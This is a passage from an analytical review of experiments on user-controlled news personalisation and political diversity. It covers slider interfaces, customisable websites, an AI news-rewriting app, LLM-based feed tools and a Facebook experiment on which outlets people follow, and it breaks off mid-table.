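Those starting points are odd for a sample of 47 Republicans and 35 Democrats, because two thirds of the participants began with a liberal selection on average. Since only 34 people were in the conservative third, at least 13 Republicans must have started in one of the liberal thirds. Liu and colleagues suggest that the Republicans in their sample may have held unusually liberal views, or that opinion had moved left since the Pew Research Center wrote the survey questions in 2017. The wording of the statements may also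 have made some participants look more liberal than they were. Many conservatives would agree that "Good diplomacy is the best way for the U.S. to ensure peace", but the program counted agreement as a liberal position on foreign policy. If the wording did have this effect, some participants who moved a slider to the right were making good use of the control to correct the program's mistake about them, not leaving a filter bubble.

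After the session, both groups agreed that they had seen diverse political perspectives. The researchers then showed the control group a chart of how its articles were distributed from left to right and asked again, and agreement dropped substantially. They didn't ask the slider group again, so the evidence that transparency makes people notice a narrow selection comes from participants without sliders. The slider group had seen the average slant on each topic throughout the session, but not the distribution, and its diversity rating was the same as the control group's before the chart.

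Slider users felt better informed about how news recommenders work but enjoyed the system less. The researchers suggest that the extra effort may have annoyed users, or that the sliders may have led them to articles they found less agreeable. They had no measurement that could distinguish between these explanations.

### Weak points in the slider results

When people are grouped by their starting value, *regression to the mean* can look like a real change. A person who scores unusually high the first time, partly by chance, will tend to score lower the second time even if nothing has happened in between. The control group should show the same effect. For extremeness, participants who began high moved by about 0.01 without sliders and by 0.40 with them, so regression can't account for the difference.

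Chance variation probably accounts for the results on voting. Liu and colleagues compared the share of up-votes in each person's first ten votes with the share in the last ten. The share rose among participants who had liked few of the first ten articles (by 0.17 without sliders and 0.19 with them) and fell among those who had liked most of them (by 0.06 and 0.09). A share based on only ten votes varies a lot by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 for someone who likes half of all articles. The researchers conclude that people who were satisfied at first became less satisfied, but the pattern appeared both with and without sliders, and chance alone would produce much the same result.

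Regression to the mean could explain why the third of participants who started with the highest viewpoint diversity lost the most. It can't explain why the average for all participants fell by 0.16 or 0.17, because it pulls high and low scores together without changing the average. The more likely cause of that fall is the votes that both groups cast, which trained the program to find more of what each person had already liked.

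The statistical evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the sliders had no effect. Liu and colleagues compared the two groups using one-tailed tests, which count only differences in one direction and so halve the p-value. That is legitimate when theory predicts the direction beforehand, but they had expected "mixed results" from the sliders. All 16 of their comparisons between the groups have p-values below 0.5, which would be unlikely if they had fixed the directions in advance. They seem to have chosen the directions to match the data.

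Doubling the published p-values gives the usual two-tailed values. Six of the 16 comparisons were below 0.05 before doubling, and three still are afterwards: extremeness in the medium third (0.046), extremeness in the high third (0.048) and average slant among all participants (0.044). The p-value for the rise in extremeness among people who started low, the main evidence that sliders can also make news more partisan, goes from 0.034 to 0.068. That comparison also relies partly on a slight fall in the control group, since the rise of 0.15 is too small on its own to distinguish from no change.

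Making many comparisons also produces some false positives. Liu and colleagues marked which results would pass a stricter threshold of 0.0125, which allows for four tests on each measure. None of the 16 comparisons between the groups passes it, even before doubling, but the fall in viewpoint diversity within each group does. The firmest result is therefore that selections became less diverse over the hour, with or without sliders. The evidence for the sliders' own effect is suggestive.

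Each third contains only 34 people, about 17 in each of the two groups. The researchers calculated afterwards that their significant findings had moderate to high statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect of a given size), between about 0.7 and 0.99. Calculating power from the effect a study found adds little, because small studies that reach significance often overestimate the effect.

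The participants also never chose between articles. The program showed them one story and they voted on it, so they could not skip an opposing headline for an agreeable one. The experiment therefore captures selective exposure in how people write the rule but not in how they pick from the results.

### Websites that readers could customise

Liu and colleagues' control group also used a personalised tool, since the program had a profile of each person and learned from their votes. Their experiment therefore shows the effect of adding reader controls to system-set personalisation, but it can't compare either arrangement with an ordinary news page.

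Dylko and Igor Dolgov, a psychologist at New Mexico State University, included that comparison in an earlier experiment, published with four colleagues in 2017. According to Newswise's *research shows technology may help speed political polarization*, they surveyed 600 students in psychology and communication classes about their politics and their views on issues such as health care and taxes. A month later they invited the students to an apparently unrelated study, to give their opinion of a new website for political news. Nearly 100 came. Pacific Standard's *Another Way Facebook and Google May Be Undermining Democracy* gives the number as 93.

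The researchers assigned these students at random to four versions of the site, all with liberal and conservative content. In one, students could choose the ideology of their sources. In another, software had already sorted the articles to suit each student's survey answers, without their knowledge. A third combined the two, so students could change what the software had set up. The last had no customisation. Students browsed for five minutes while the researchers recorded what they clicked and how long they read.

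Both kinds of customisation reduced students' clicks on opposing articles and the time they spent on them, and the automatic kind reduced both more. Dylko reported in the University at Buffalo's *Study finds customized content on political websites hurts democracy* (2017) that customisation also led students to read more like-minded articles. The effects were strongest among political moderates.

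According to Pacific Standard, the researchers attributed the difference between automatic and chosen sorting to people's wish to see themselves as fair-minded. In their account, students who deliberately filter out the other side have to notice doing it and may look at an opposing article now and then to feel better, whereas automatic filtering gives them nothing to feel bad about. The researchers suggested that websites could make readers set their filters again on every visit. The explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess because the experiment didn't measure how students saw themselves.

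The proposed explanation for the result for moderates is that strong partisans know the issues well enough to rebut opposing arguments, so they need a filter less. A simpler possibility is that moderates had more room to change, since students who already read almost nothing from the other side can't cut back much further.

The result for automatic sorting is also partly mechanical, because students will click on fewer opposing articles if software removes them from the page, whatever their tastes. It shows that sorting changes exposure, but it is weaker evidence of what students would have chosen from a full page. In the user-customisable version, the narrowing came from the students' own choices, so it is better evidence of selective exposure.

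With 93 students split among four versions, or about 23 in each, a conventional test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.85 standard deviations or larger, which is a big effect by the standards of media research. Comparing everyone who had user controls with everyone who did not lowers that threshold to roughly 0.6. Differences between moderates and partisans are harder still to detect. Students also had only five minutes, enough to read one or two articles in full, so a single click could change a student's result a good deal.

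In *Impact of Customizability Technology on Political Polarization*, the same six researchers (Dylko, Dolgov and colleagues, 2018) found that user control weakened the link between automatic customisation and selective exposure. This may be good news for user settings, but two quite different situations would produce this result.

User control can halve the effect of automatic sorting and still either widen or narrow what readers see, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that on a site without reader controls, automatic sorting cuts the share of clicks going to opposing articles from 40% to 20%. On a site with reader controls, that 20-point drop could shrink to 10 points in two ways. Readers might use the controls to undo some of the sorting, so that the share falls only from 40% to 30%. They would then see more of the other side than readers with automatic sorting alone. But readers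 might instead use the controls to narrow their own news, bringing the share down to 25%. That would leave less for automatic sorting to remove, and adding it might lower the share to 15%. These readers would have the narrowest news of any group.

The 2017 experiment gives some support to the view that user controls entrench existing opinions, since students with only their own controls also read less from the other side. Dolgov told Newswise that students who could change a pre-sorted site might look for one or two alternative opinions, "but generally they will customize away from alternative opinions", though he said earlier research had found people using controls to seek out other views.

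These results and the slider experiment conflict less than they seem to, because the controls were added to different starting points. The students' controls narrowed what they read on a page with no personalisation. The sliders were added to a tool that already personalised, where they made most participants' selections less extreme but did not change the rate at which viewpoint diversity fell. Sliders may therefore improve matters when they replace a news app's silent algorithm, but make them worse when a newspaper adds them to a common front page.

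Dylko and colleagues also reported that selective exposure mediated the relationship between customisation and polarised attitudes, meaning that their data fit a chain in which customisation leads people to read more like-minded news, and that reading makes their attitudes more extreme. Random assignment supports only the first link, from customisation to reading. The researchers didn't assign students to read one side, so students whose views were already hardening may have chosen more like-minded articles for that reason. The Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, which found no measurable change in attitudes, is much stronger evidence on the second link, from reading to attitudes.

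### Readers who want a mix and readers who don't

Both experiments report averages, which can hide opposite preferences among readers. Sean Munson and Paul Resnick looked for such differences in a 2010 experiment. They gave people collections of political opinion items that varied in how many were agreeable and how many were challenging, and asked how satisfied they were. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, people were dissatisfied when most of the items went against their views. When most items agreed with them, some people became more satisfied as the list grew more agreeable, and others did not.

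Munson and Resnick distinguished *challenge-averse* readers from *diversity-seeking* ones. Resnick, Garrett and colleagues (2013), in *Bursting Your (Filter) Bubble*, describe diversity-seeking readers as people who prefer a collection with some opposing articles to a purely agreeable one. According to *Data Portraits and Intermediary Topics* (2016), a study of how to encourage people to explore politically diverse profiles, these readers are a minority.

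Munson and Resnick also tested whether presentation could make challenge-averse readers more satisfied with a mixed list. Highlighting the agreeable items did not make these readers more satisfied overall, and putting those items first seemed to make them less satisfied.

An average effect can hide opposite responses from diversity-seeking and challenge-averse readers. Suppose 100 readers each have a feed in which 30% of the articles oppose their views, and the app gives them a slider to change that share. If 40 diversity-seeking readers raise it to 45% and 60 challenge-averse readers lower it to 20%, the average is still 30%. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the slider has no effect, although every reader used it and most narrowed their news.

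Liu and colleagues designed their experiment expecting sliders to let challenge-averse people move further towards the extremes and diversity-seeking people move the other way. But they grouped participants by what the program initially offered them, which depends on their opinions, rather than by how much variety they like. A committed liberal may be curious about conservative arguments, and a centrist may dislike both sides. The results therefore show that people moved in different directions, but not that they did so because some like variety more than others.

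"Challenge-averse" may also be too strong a label. Garrett and Resnick (2011), in *Resisting Political Fragmentation on the Internet*, argue from earlier research that people crave agreement more than they avoid disagreement. These two preferences look the same in a list of fixed length, because adding an opposing article means removing an agreeable one. If the list can grow, people who mainly want agreement should like ten agreeable articles and five opposing ones nearly as much as the ten agreeable ones alone, whereas people who mainly dislike disagreement should like the longer list much less. The first result would be a reason to add opposing items by making the selection longer, and a designer could easily test for it. Resnick and colleagues propose another variation, in which an aggregator applies a higher quality standard to opposing stories and shows only the best of them.

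An app could treat readers differently if it knew in advance who would respond to encouragement to read diverse political views. Munson, Lee and Resnick (2013) investigated who would respond in *Encouraging Reading of Diverse Political Viewpoints with a Browser Widget*. They built a browser extension called Balancer that showed people the political lean of the news sites they visited each week. A cartoon figure on a tightrope tilted when their reading leaned too far to one side, and the extension suggested sites that would restore the balance. Some users got this feedback immediately, while a control group got it after 28 days.

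The feedback had a small effect on people whose reading leaned left. Their balance score, on a scale from 1 to 11, moved 0.28 towards the centre, compared with 0.15 in the control group. For the median left-leaning user, who made about 187 visits to news sites in four weeks, the difference amounts to around four extra visits to a strongly conservative site. Few right-leaning readers took part, and their results were too uncertain to show an effect.

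The researchers then tested whether age, gender, ideology or any of five standard personality traits predicted which users would change, and none did. Such a trait may still exist, because these users were not typical readers. They had chosen to install a tool for balancing their news, their average age was 36.7, and they were mostly male and liberal. But for now, news apps have no known way to guess from a profile which readers want variety.

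The labels "diversity-seeking" and "challenge-averse" may not describe fixed kinds of people. Munson and colleagues list several circumstances in which people are more willing to read the other side, such as when they are curious about a topic, expect the information to be useful, or feel that fairness requires it. The same reader could be diversity-seeking about a new trade agreement and challenge-averse about abortion. None of these experiments followed the same people across topics and over time to see whether their preferences held.

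### An hour of paid attention

The sessions were short, but participants were randomly assigned to have sliders or not. Both groups drew on the same articles under the same conditions, so a difference between them that is too large for chance is an effect of the sliders. Records of people's ordinary news habits can't isolate such an effect, because people who use controls differ from those who ignore them.

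However, the sessions hardly resemble ordinary reading. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people earned $15 for voting on 30 articles in an hour. Munson and colleagues did not pay participants when they first tested their tightrope walker on Digg and Reddit, two websites where users vote on news stories. Among the 178 people who installed the extension, the median participant opened 0.4 news stories a day from those sites. At that rate, 30 articles would take 75 days. After three months, only six people had read enough to complete the experiment.

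Over 75 days, readers might set a slider once and forget it, move it a little further each week, or return to the default when the novelty wears off. A single hour shows only their first adjustments to an unfamiliar control, and Liu and colleagues warn that long-term behaviour on commercial systems may differ. Participants also could not switch to another app. Readers outside the laboratory can, so an app with a well-balanced selection may lose the people it was supposed to reach if they dislike what it selects.

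The choice of measurement also affects the answer. Liu and colleagues measured what the program would recommend, Dylko's team measured clicks and reading time, and Munson and Resnick measured satisfaction. *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement* (Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan, 2026) makes a similar point about the wider research. Experiments that let people choose what to read often find that they pick agreeable political information, while many studies of large platforms count likes and shares. Whether people seem to pay attention to other content depends on which of these measures a researcher uses.

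Nobody appears to have repeated any of these three experiments with newer systems in 2025 or 2026. Dolgov had planned a larger version of his, in which students from two universities would use a working news site over a longer period. More recent studies have instead tested AI news apps that readers use in their own time, with a language model carrying out their instructions.

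## Experiments with AI tools that follow the reader's instructions

In *News Customization with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) had several thousand Americans test settings that change how news articles are written, rather than which stories appear. They built a phone app, TailorMadeTimes, that took its articles from the Associated Press, a large American news agency.

### One story in eight versions

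TailorMadeTimes added about 112 articles a day, and every reader got the same ones. The app ranked them by how recent they were and how often news outlets had lately mentioned the people, countries and events in them.

Software running on OpenAI's GPT-4o models then produced the versions of each article. It first checked which versions would be appropriate, ruling out, for example, entertaining versions of stories about death or terrorism. Next it wrote a summary of about 300 words, the *Regular* version, which readers saw by default. It then rewrote the summary in up to seven other ways: Liberal, Conservative, Facts Only, More Positive, More Negative, Entertaining and Less Complex. For each rewrite, the model had to list the sentences it would change and justify each change before making it.

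The changes were mostly small. In February 2025, the app carried a story about Republican members of Congress worried about Donald Trump's overhaul of the government, led by Elon Musk. In the Conservative version, they had "thoughtful concerns" about "ambitious" reforms. The Liberal version had a headline about bipartisan criticism of the plan "for Overreach". In the Facts Only version, the Republicans "expressed concerns".

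Chopra and colleagues checked whether the rewrites preserved the facts by splitting 59,092 article versions into separate claims and comparing the central ones. The rewrites kept 96.5% of the central facts in the Regular versions, and the Regular versions supported 96.3% of the central facts in the rewrites. The political versions were about as faithful as the average. The More Positive and More Negative versions were the least faithful. The More Positive versions left out nearly 9% of the central facts, and about 8% of the central facts in the More Negative versions had no match in the Regular versions.

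The researchers also asked 1,169 people to compare rewrites with the Regular version. About 70% correctly picked out a Liberal, Conservative or Facts Only version. Guessing alone would be right half the time, so 70% suggests that people noticed the change in only about 40% of cases. The political slant was therefore mild, and the results may not carry over to an app with a stronger one.

### What readers chose

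The main experiment ran in two waves, in October and November 2024 and in January and February 2025. Of 17,854 people who took a first survey, 3,478 installed the app. For ten days, the researchers paid these participants $1 for each day they read at least three articles. Participants could then use the app unpaid for another ten days.

The researchers randomly divided the readers into three groups. One group of 747 could choose among all the versions except Facts Only. For another 718, Facts Only replaced the Liberal and Conservative versions. The remaining 2,000 or so, the control group, received every article in one fixed, unlabeled version and did not know that other versions existed. Nobody learned about the settings until after installing the app, so the settings could not affect who joined.

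This is how the two groups with settings divided their reading time during the paid period:

| Version | Menu with political versions | Menu with Facts Only |
|---|---|---|
| Regular (the default) | 37% | 18% |
| Liberal | 17% | not offered |
| Conservative | 8% | not offered |
| Facts Only | not offered | 46% |
| Entertaining, Less Complex, More Positive and More Negative together | 38% | 36% |

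Democrats spent 24% of their time in the Liberal version, and Republicans spent 25% of theirs in the Conservative version. Readers used the one-tap slant settings to get like-minded news, as Sunstein feared, and hardly anyone used them to read the other side's version. Readers tried several versions at first and then mostly stayed with one. Voters spent 27% of their time in the political versions and non-voters only 8%, so people already engaged in politics wanted slanted news the most.

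These figures are shares of reading time, not of readers. The share would be the same whether a quarter of Democrats read only Liberal versions or all Democrats spent a quarter of their reading time on them.

Readers with the other menu chose Facts Only far more often than any other option, and it was the most popular choice among both Democrats and Republicans. When the payments stopped, its share rose slightly, to about half. Chopra and colleagues conclude that most people prefer neutral reporting, while a sizeable minority want news that agrees with their politics.

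The evidence for a neutral majority is good but indirect, because no reader could choose between Facts Only and a political version. Time spent on the other four rewrites barely differed between the two menus, so the 46% of reading time that went to Facts Only roughly equals the 25% that went to political versions on the other menu plus the 19 points that Regular lost. Many readers who would have chosen a political version probably took Facts Only when they couldn't have one. If a single menu had offered everything and all of those readers had kept their political versions, Facts Only would have drawn about 21% of reading time, slightly less than the Liberal and Conservative versions together.

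The groups also differ in timing. The Facts Only readers all come from early 2025, while the group with political versions also includes readers from the weeks around a presidential election. The trial's public registration, Chopra (2024), *AI Customization and the Market for News*, lists a planned sample of 2,500 people and no Facts Only group. The researchers added that option in the second wave, after the first had drawn only 1,439 people.

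The setting's name may also have attracted people, since few would object to news that keeps to the facts. The control group offers a partial test because its members did not know which version they had. After the payments ended, Facts Only accounted for 21% of the control group's reading time, compared with the 17% it would get if people read all six versions equally. Control readers who had complained beforehand that the news was too opinionated also spent more time in the app if they had received Facts Only. So people seem to like the text itself, but the label and the chance to choose it account for much of the 46%.

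Readers who chose a political version may have been trying to correct for bias they saw in the news. People who had said the news was too conservative spent more time in the Liberal version, and people who had said it was too liberal spent more time in the Conservative one. As in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, such readers can narrow their news without wanting to avoid the other side.

### Readers without settings

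In the control group, which version people had made little difference to how long they read. Once the payments ended, readers with the More Negative version spent nearly as much time in the app as those with the Regular one. Readers who could choose among political versions spent only 1% of their time in More Negative. A system that learns from reading time would detect little dislike of gloomy news, although people avoid it when they have a labelled choice. User-set and system-set personalisation can therefore give the same person quite different news.

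Readers with settings were also more satisfied with the news they read than the control group, by 0.19 standard deviations if their menu included Facts Only and 0.09 if it included the political versions. Most of the gap came from control readers who got the Conservative, More Negative, More Positive or Entertaining version. Control readers who got Regular, Facts Only or Less Complex were not significantly less satisfied than people with settings. A news app might therefore get much of this benefit by writing plainly for everyone.

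Chopra and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes. They measured how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other, and how consistently liberal or conservative their positions were on five issues, including gun control and immigration. Both measures barely moved in either group with settings. There was also no visible effect on the attitudes of control readers who received only Liberal or only Conservative versions, which they hadn't chosen.

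But people used the app for only about four minutes a day, or 40 minutes over the ten paid days. A typical Democrat would have read Liberal versions for only about ten of those minutes. The experiment is good evidence that a few minutes of mildly slanted writing don't polarise people, but it can't show what years of it would do.

Interest in the settings was also limited. In a separate experiment, the researchers offered the app to 5,005 people without paying them to install it. Including settings in the offer raised the share who installed the app by about 40%, from 6.8% to 9.6%, but nine in ten people still declined the version with settings. Those who installed it used it for about two minutes on the first day, and their use fell quickly after that. Menus with political versions and menus with Facts Only attracted people equally well.

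### Neutral news and wider news

A preference for neutral writing should reassure anyone worried about echo chambers, but neutral news is not necessarily diverse, since ten centrist articles score 0 for viewpoint diversity. A reader who switches from Liberal to Facts Only gets less slanted news but not a wider range of positions. A neutral article may report several positions, which a single score for the whole article can't capture. Chopra and colleagues did not measure viewpoint diversity. Every reader had the same stories, so the settings could change diversity only through how those stories were written.

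Because the stories were fixed, readers also had less room to avoid unwelcome facts. A Republican who chose the Conservative version in February 2025 still learned that Republican lawmakers were worried about Trump's plans, whereas a setting that selects conservative articles might have dropped the story. In Suen's model, a like-minded source is useful only if it sometimes reports unwelcome news, and the rewritten versions usually kept such news. Letting readers choose the slant of the writing therefore seems less likely to entrench their views than letting them choose the slant of the articles selected.

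Most commercial tools can do both, and an experiment with AP stories alone can't show how readers would use the selection. Economists have studied that more directly by letting people choose their outlets. The participants in the AP experiment were also unusual because they were willing to try an AI news app. Of these participants, 43% were Democrats and 24% Republicans, and 88% had at least some college education.

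### From a written instruction to a ranking

Sliders offer only the options their designers thought of. A tool that accepts written instructions lets a reader ask for almost anything, but the software has to turn those instructions into a ranking of articles. Several research groups have built such tools, mostly for Bluesky, a social network that lets outside developers create feeds for its users.

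Bonsai is an AI tool that El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2025) developed at Princeton University. The user writes a description of the feed they want, and the software builds it in four steps.

1. A language model turns the description into a list of suggested sources and a list of things to include or limit. The user can edit both.
2. The software collects recent posts from those sources, up to 100 from each.
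3. The language model gives every post a score from 0 to 10. Posts that match a "strongly preferred" item get 8 to 10, and posts that match a "shown less often" item get 1 or 2. A post that the user never wants to see gets 0, and the software removes it.
4. The software ranks the remaining posts by relevance (the score from step 3), recency and popularity, and combines the three rankings using weights that the user picks from a few presets.

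The last step can weaken an instruction considerably. Suppose a feed has three posts, and each ranking gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. Relevance has weight w, and recency and popularity share the remaining 1 − w. The post that best fits the instruction is also the oldest and least popular, so it gets 2w points. The second-best fit is the newest and most popular, so it gets w + 2(1 − w) points. The best fit ranks first only if w is greater than two thirds.

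Political slant can enter at any of the first three steps, sometimes through a word that sounds neutral. One participant asked for sources that were "trustworthy, respectable, and neutral", adding that "a bit of liberal bias is ok, but I don't want conservative outlets". Adding more posts would not bring back the conservative outlets this rule excludes. Another participant was uneasy about writing such rules, although they thought they were already creating an echo chamber through their ordinary feeds. That unease slightly supports the suggestion by Dylko's team that people filter less when they have to notice themselves doing it.

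Participants used Bonsai both to widen and to narrow what they saw. One was pleased to get articles from newspapers they didn't usually follow, while a few worried that more control could create echo chambers. Several asked for less politics of any kind. Removing politics from a feed doesn't entrench a view, but it also keeps out opposing arguments.

Bonsai runs a large language model on every post, which would be slow and expensive on a platform with billions of items. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, designed a cheaper method that works with an ordinary recommender. It adds the instruction to the usual score:

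new score = ordinary score + w × v

Here v is an estimate of how satisfied the user would be with an item, given the request, and w is the weight on the request. The ordinary score mostly predicts engagement, such as likes and clicks. To estimate v with little computation, the researchers had a language model judge 220,000 request-film pairs. They used the judgements to train a smaller system that turns each request and each film into a list of numbers and multiplies the lists together. The system can process the films in advance, so each new request takes only one quick calculation by a language model.

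In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues ranked the films by each score separately and then averaged the two rankings, because this worked better than adding the scores. The result can depend heavily on w, the weight given to the request. Suppose a reader of a conservative feed asks for articles that disagree with them. Among 1,000 articles, the best match for the request ranks 600th on predicted engagement, while a familiar conservative article ranks 500th on the request and 5th on engagement. The requested article ranks higher overall only if w is more than about 54%. Carroll and colleagues expect platforms to choose w by testing, though they say a platform could let users set it. A platform that tests for engagement could therefore accept the reader's instruction but give it little effect.

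### Vague requests and requests for variety

People often find it hard to describe the feed they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this with a language model that interviews the user about the purpose of the feed, its topics and the qualities of a good post. The model then writes detailed instructions from the answers, and a language model uses them to filter and rate posts.

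All 400 participants first described a feed in their own words. Half then went through the interview, and the other half wrote a second description using written tips. Each participant compared two unlabelled feeds, one based on their first description and the other on the interview or second description. Among those who had the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 29% preferred the original and 23% were neutral. The group with written tips was split almost evenly, so the gain came from the interview and not just from a second attempt.

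One participant first asked for "unbiased news" from reliable sources. The instructions that came out of the interview specified a US-focused feed, favoured posts with links to sources, penalised "partisan takes" and foreign news without clear relevance to the United States, and removed pure opinion. They were much more detailed than the original request, but they also limited the feed's subjects and ruled out arguments from any side. Other readers might have meant something quite different by "unbiased", such as hearing the best argument from each party.

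In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) studied how people use several kinds of control at once. In their tool for Bluesky, users could press buttons on a post, filter by keyword or author, set weights, or write a request. A language model could suggest rules, which took effect only if the user accepted them, but it did not rank any posts. The keyword filters often missed what people meant. One participant who wanted less political content couldn't find keywords that captured it, and moved particular authors down the feed instead. Participants also found that settings could change their feeds more than they wanted, as when one pressed the button for more on a few food posts and soon had a feed full of food.

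Six of the ten participants in the main study wanted more variety, more balance or some unfamiliar posts, but none of them could ask for it directly. One wanted about 10% of the feed to be chosen regardless of their preferences. The problem goes beyond the design of the buttons, because these tools score each post separately and balance is a property of the whole list. A model judging whether a single post fits the instruction "show me both sides" cannot take into account whether the list already contains nine posts from the left.

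A different ranking rule would solve this. Suppose a feed has ten places, and each left-leaning post scores 8 and each right-leaning post scores 7. Sorting by score fills the feed with left-leaning posts, if there are enough of them. If the software instead subtracts 2 points from a post for every post from the same side already on the list, the two sides alternate and get five places each. Goyal and colleagues suggest that future tools let users set goals for the whole feed, including balance between viewpoints.

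None of the four projects measured the political diversity of the feeds, and none tested what happens when readers choose how many items they get.

| Tool | Who tried it | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonsai (El Malki and colleagues) | 15 Bluesky users, nearly all academics, for a median of 11 days | Users' experiences, and whether posts fitted the instructions | Reviewers judged 70% of posts relevant and said that 7% should have been excluded |
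| Interview (Popowski and colleagues) | 400 online participants, in one session | Which feed and which posts people liked | More people preferred the interview's feed than their original one |
| Pilot (Goyal and colleagues) | 7 and then 10 participants, in sessions of about an hour | What people tried to express, and how much effort and trust it involved | Participants used different controls for different jobs |
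| CTRL-Rec (Carroll and colleagues) | 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site | Sense of control, satisfaction and engagement | Control and satisfaction rose, and engagement did not fall |

These projects show that written instructions can change a feed and that people often like the result. But people can like a narrow feed as much as a wide one, so the results don't show whether instructions lead readers to see more viewpoints.

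### Questions that carry a slant

Someone who asks a conversational assistant "What are the benefits of rent control?" has set a criterion, perhaps without noticing. An assistant that looks for sources matching the question will favour articles about benefits. If half of the available articles are critical of rent control and the wording makes each of them a quarter as likely to be picked as a favourable one, an answer that draws on five sources has about a one-in-three chance of including no critical article.

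In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao had participants look for information on topics such as health care, student loans and sanctuary cities (cities that limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement), with either a conventional search engine or a conversational assistant that ran on a language model. Those with the assistant asked more questions that favoured their existing views. In a second experiment, the researchers made the assistant express opinions, and participants' questions became even more one-sided when it agreed with them. One likely reason is that people type a few keywords into a search engine but write whole sentences to an assistant, which leaves more room for assumptions. The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and a newer assistant may be more likely to challenge a loaded question, though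 that would change its answers more than the way people ask.

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (2025), Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky found across 21 studies that people's existing beliefs influenced the search terms they chose, on ordinary search engines as well as AI tools. The narrow results limited how much people changed their minds. When the researchers made a search tool return broader results, people updated their beliefs more. Participants searched for information on health and money as well as politics, so the cause need not be partisan loyalty, and people may just type the idea they already have in mind.

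People who ask slanted questions may not want slanted answers. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge 24 language models' answers to 30 political questions. Participants made about 180,000 judgements, comparing answers and rating their slant. Both Republicans and Democrats saw many of the answers as leaning left. The researchers also instructed models to answer neutrally, and partisans rated neutral answers highest. Republicans also became somewhat more interested in using the models.

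This finding agrees with the popularity of Facts Only, and it comes from a larger group of people who did not have to install anything. But the researchers wrote the questions, so participants could not build their own assumptions into them. A person can prefer the more neutral of two answers and still ask an assistant only about the harms of a policy they dislike. The assistant might then describe those harms calmly and accurately, and the person could reasonably rate the answer as neutral.

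## Field experiments in which people choose their own outlets

Readers of the AP app could change how a story was written but not where it came from. Many people do choose their outlets, by following a newspaper on social media, selecting names in an aggregator or telling an assistant which sources to use. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, studied that choice in a five-week experiment in early 2025 on Facebook, where following an outlet's page brings its posts into the user's feed. Donghee Jo, an economist at Northeastern University, had earlier built a news app in South Korea to find out how choosing outlets affects readers' opinions.

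### The outlets people follow and the ones they want

Braghieri and colleagues recruited American Facebook users through ads that did not reveal the subject of the study. In total, 3,353 people took a first survey, and 2,182 of them returned a week later for the experiment. With participants' permission, the researchers collected the list of news pages each person followed, about six on average. Each outlet had a slant score from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on the average politics of the Facebook users who shared its articles. It also had a reliability score from 0 to 100 from NewsGuard, a company whose analysts check outlets against nine criteria, such as correcting errors and separating news from opinion.

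The researchers explained the slant and reliability scores and asked participants to mark their ideal combination on a grid. On average, participants wanted a list that was less partisan and more reliable than their own. The gap was 0.39 in slant, roughly the distance between MSNBC and The New York Times, and 15 points in reliability. Liberals still wanted a left-leaning list and conservatives a right-leaning one.

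Misjudgement explains part of the gap. Participants judged the reliability of their lists poorly, with a correlation of only 0.19 between perceived and actual scores, and 31% of those with low-reliability lists thought their lists were highly reliable. They judged slant much better, with a correlation of 0.61. Few mistook a left-leaning list for a right-leaning one or vice versa, so misjudgement can't explain much of the gap in slant.

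Braghieri and colleagues think that most of that gap arises because people don't choose their lists deliberately. Only 28% of participants said they usually followed a news page because they had looked for it, while 55% said they had seen someone share a post from it and 17% said Facebook had suggested it. Only 16% considered how a new page would complement the ones they already followed. When asked to name the last news page they had followed, 70% couldn't remember it, and of those who said they could, only 8% named the right one.

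Participants may also have described a more respectable list than they wanted, particularly as the survey had just explained what slant and reliability were. People's stated media preferences can differ from their behaviour, and *Media Measurement Matters*, a study of partisan media and persuasion, reached different conclusions about opposing sources depending on whether it used stated preferences or records of media use. In the Facebook experiment, participants later moved their lists towards their stated ideals, which suggests that these ideals were at least partly sincere, although the researchers had also chosen which outlets to show them.

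### A page with twelve outlets

In the second survey, some participants saw a page with two lists. One listed up to twelve outlets they already followed, each with an unfollow button, and the other listed twelve outlets they didn't follow, each with a follow button. Clicking a button immediately changed the person's real Facebook account. The researchers didn't pay or encourage people to make changes.

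To build the second list, the researchers divided popular US news outlets into six groups and took two from each. These were the standard choices, with their slant scores:

| | Higher reliability | Lower reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | The Wall Street Journal (0.28), National Review (0.90) | Fox News (0.80), The Political Insider (0.90) |
| Moderate | Business Insider (−0.06), USA Today (−0.06) | ABC News (−0.16), AOL (0.01) |
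| Liberal | The New York Times (−0.55), NPR (−0.61) | Mother Jones (−0.87), VICE (−0.63) |

If a participant already followed one of these outlets, the researchers replaced it with the next most popular outlet in its group. They excluded every outlet with a reliability score below 60 to avoid spreading misinformation. The twelve outlets have an average slant of −0.004, almost exactly the centre.

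One group saw only this page. A second group also saw the slant of each outlet and of their own list, and a third saw the page with the reliability of each instead. A fourth group got the reliability information without the page, and a control group got nothing.

The design tests whether people's lists already reflect what they want. If they do, a page that contains no new information should change little, and people should act on useful information about reliability even without the page. Instead, among those who saw only the page, 71% followed or unfollowed at least one outlet. By the end of the experiment, this group had added 1.9 outlets on average, compared with 0.09 in the group that got reliability information without the page.

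The page saved people too little effort to explain such a large difference. Finding and following an outlet on Facebook takes about three seconds, which is worth 2.5 cents at the roughly $30 an hour that participants earned for taking the surveys. Braghieri and colleagues conclude that people rarely think about their lists unless something prompts them to.

The table shows how each group's list differed from the control group's. *Absolute average slant* is the distance of a list's average slant from the centre, in either direction. The control group had an absolute average slant of 0.45 and an average reliability of 86.5.

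| Group | Absolute average slant, at once | Absolute average slant, four weeks later | Reliability, at once | Reliability, four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
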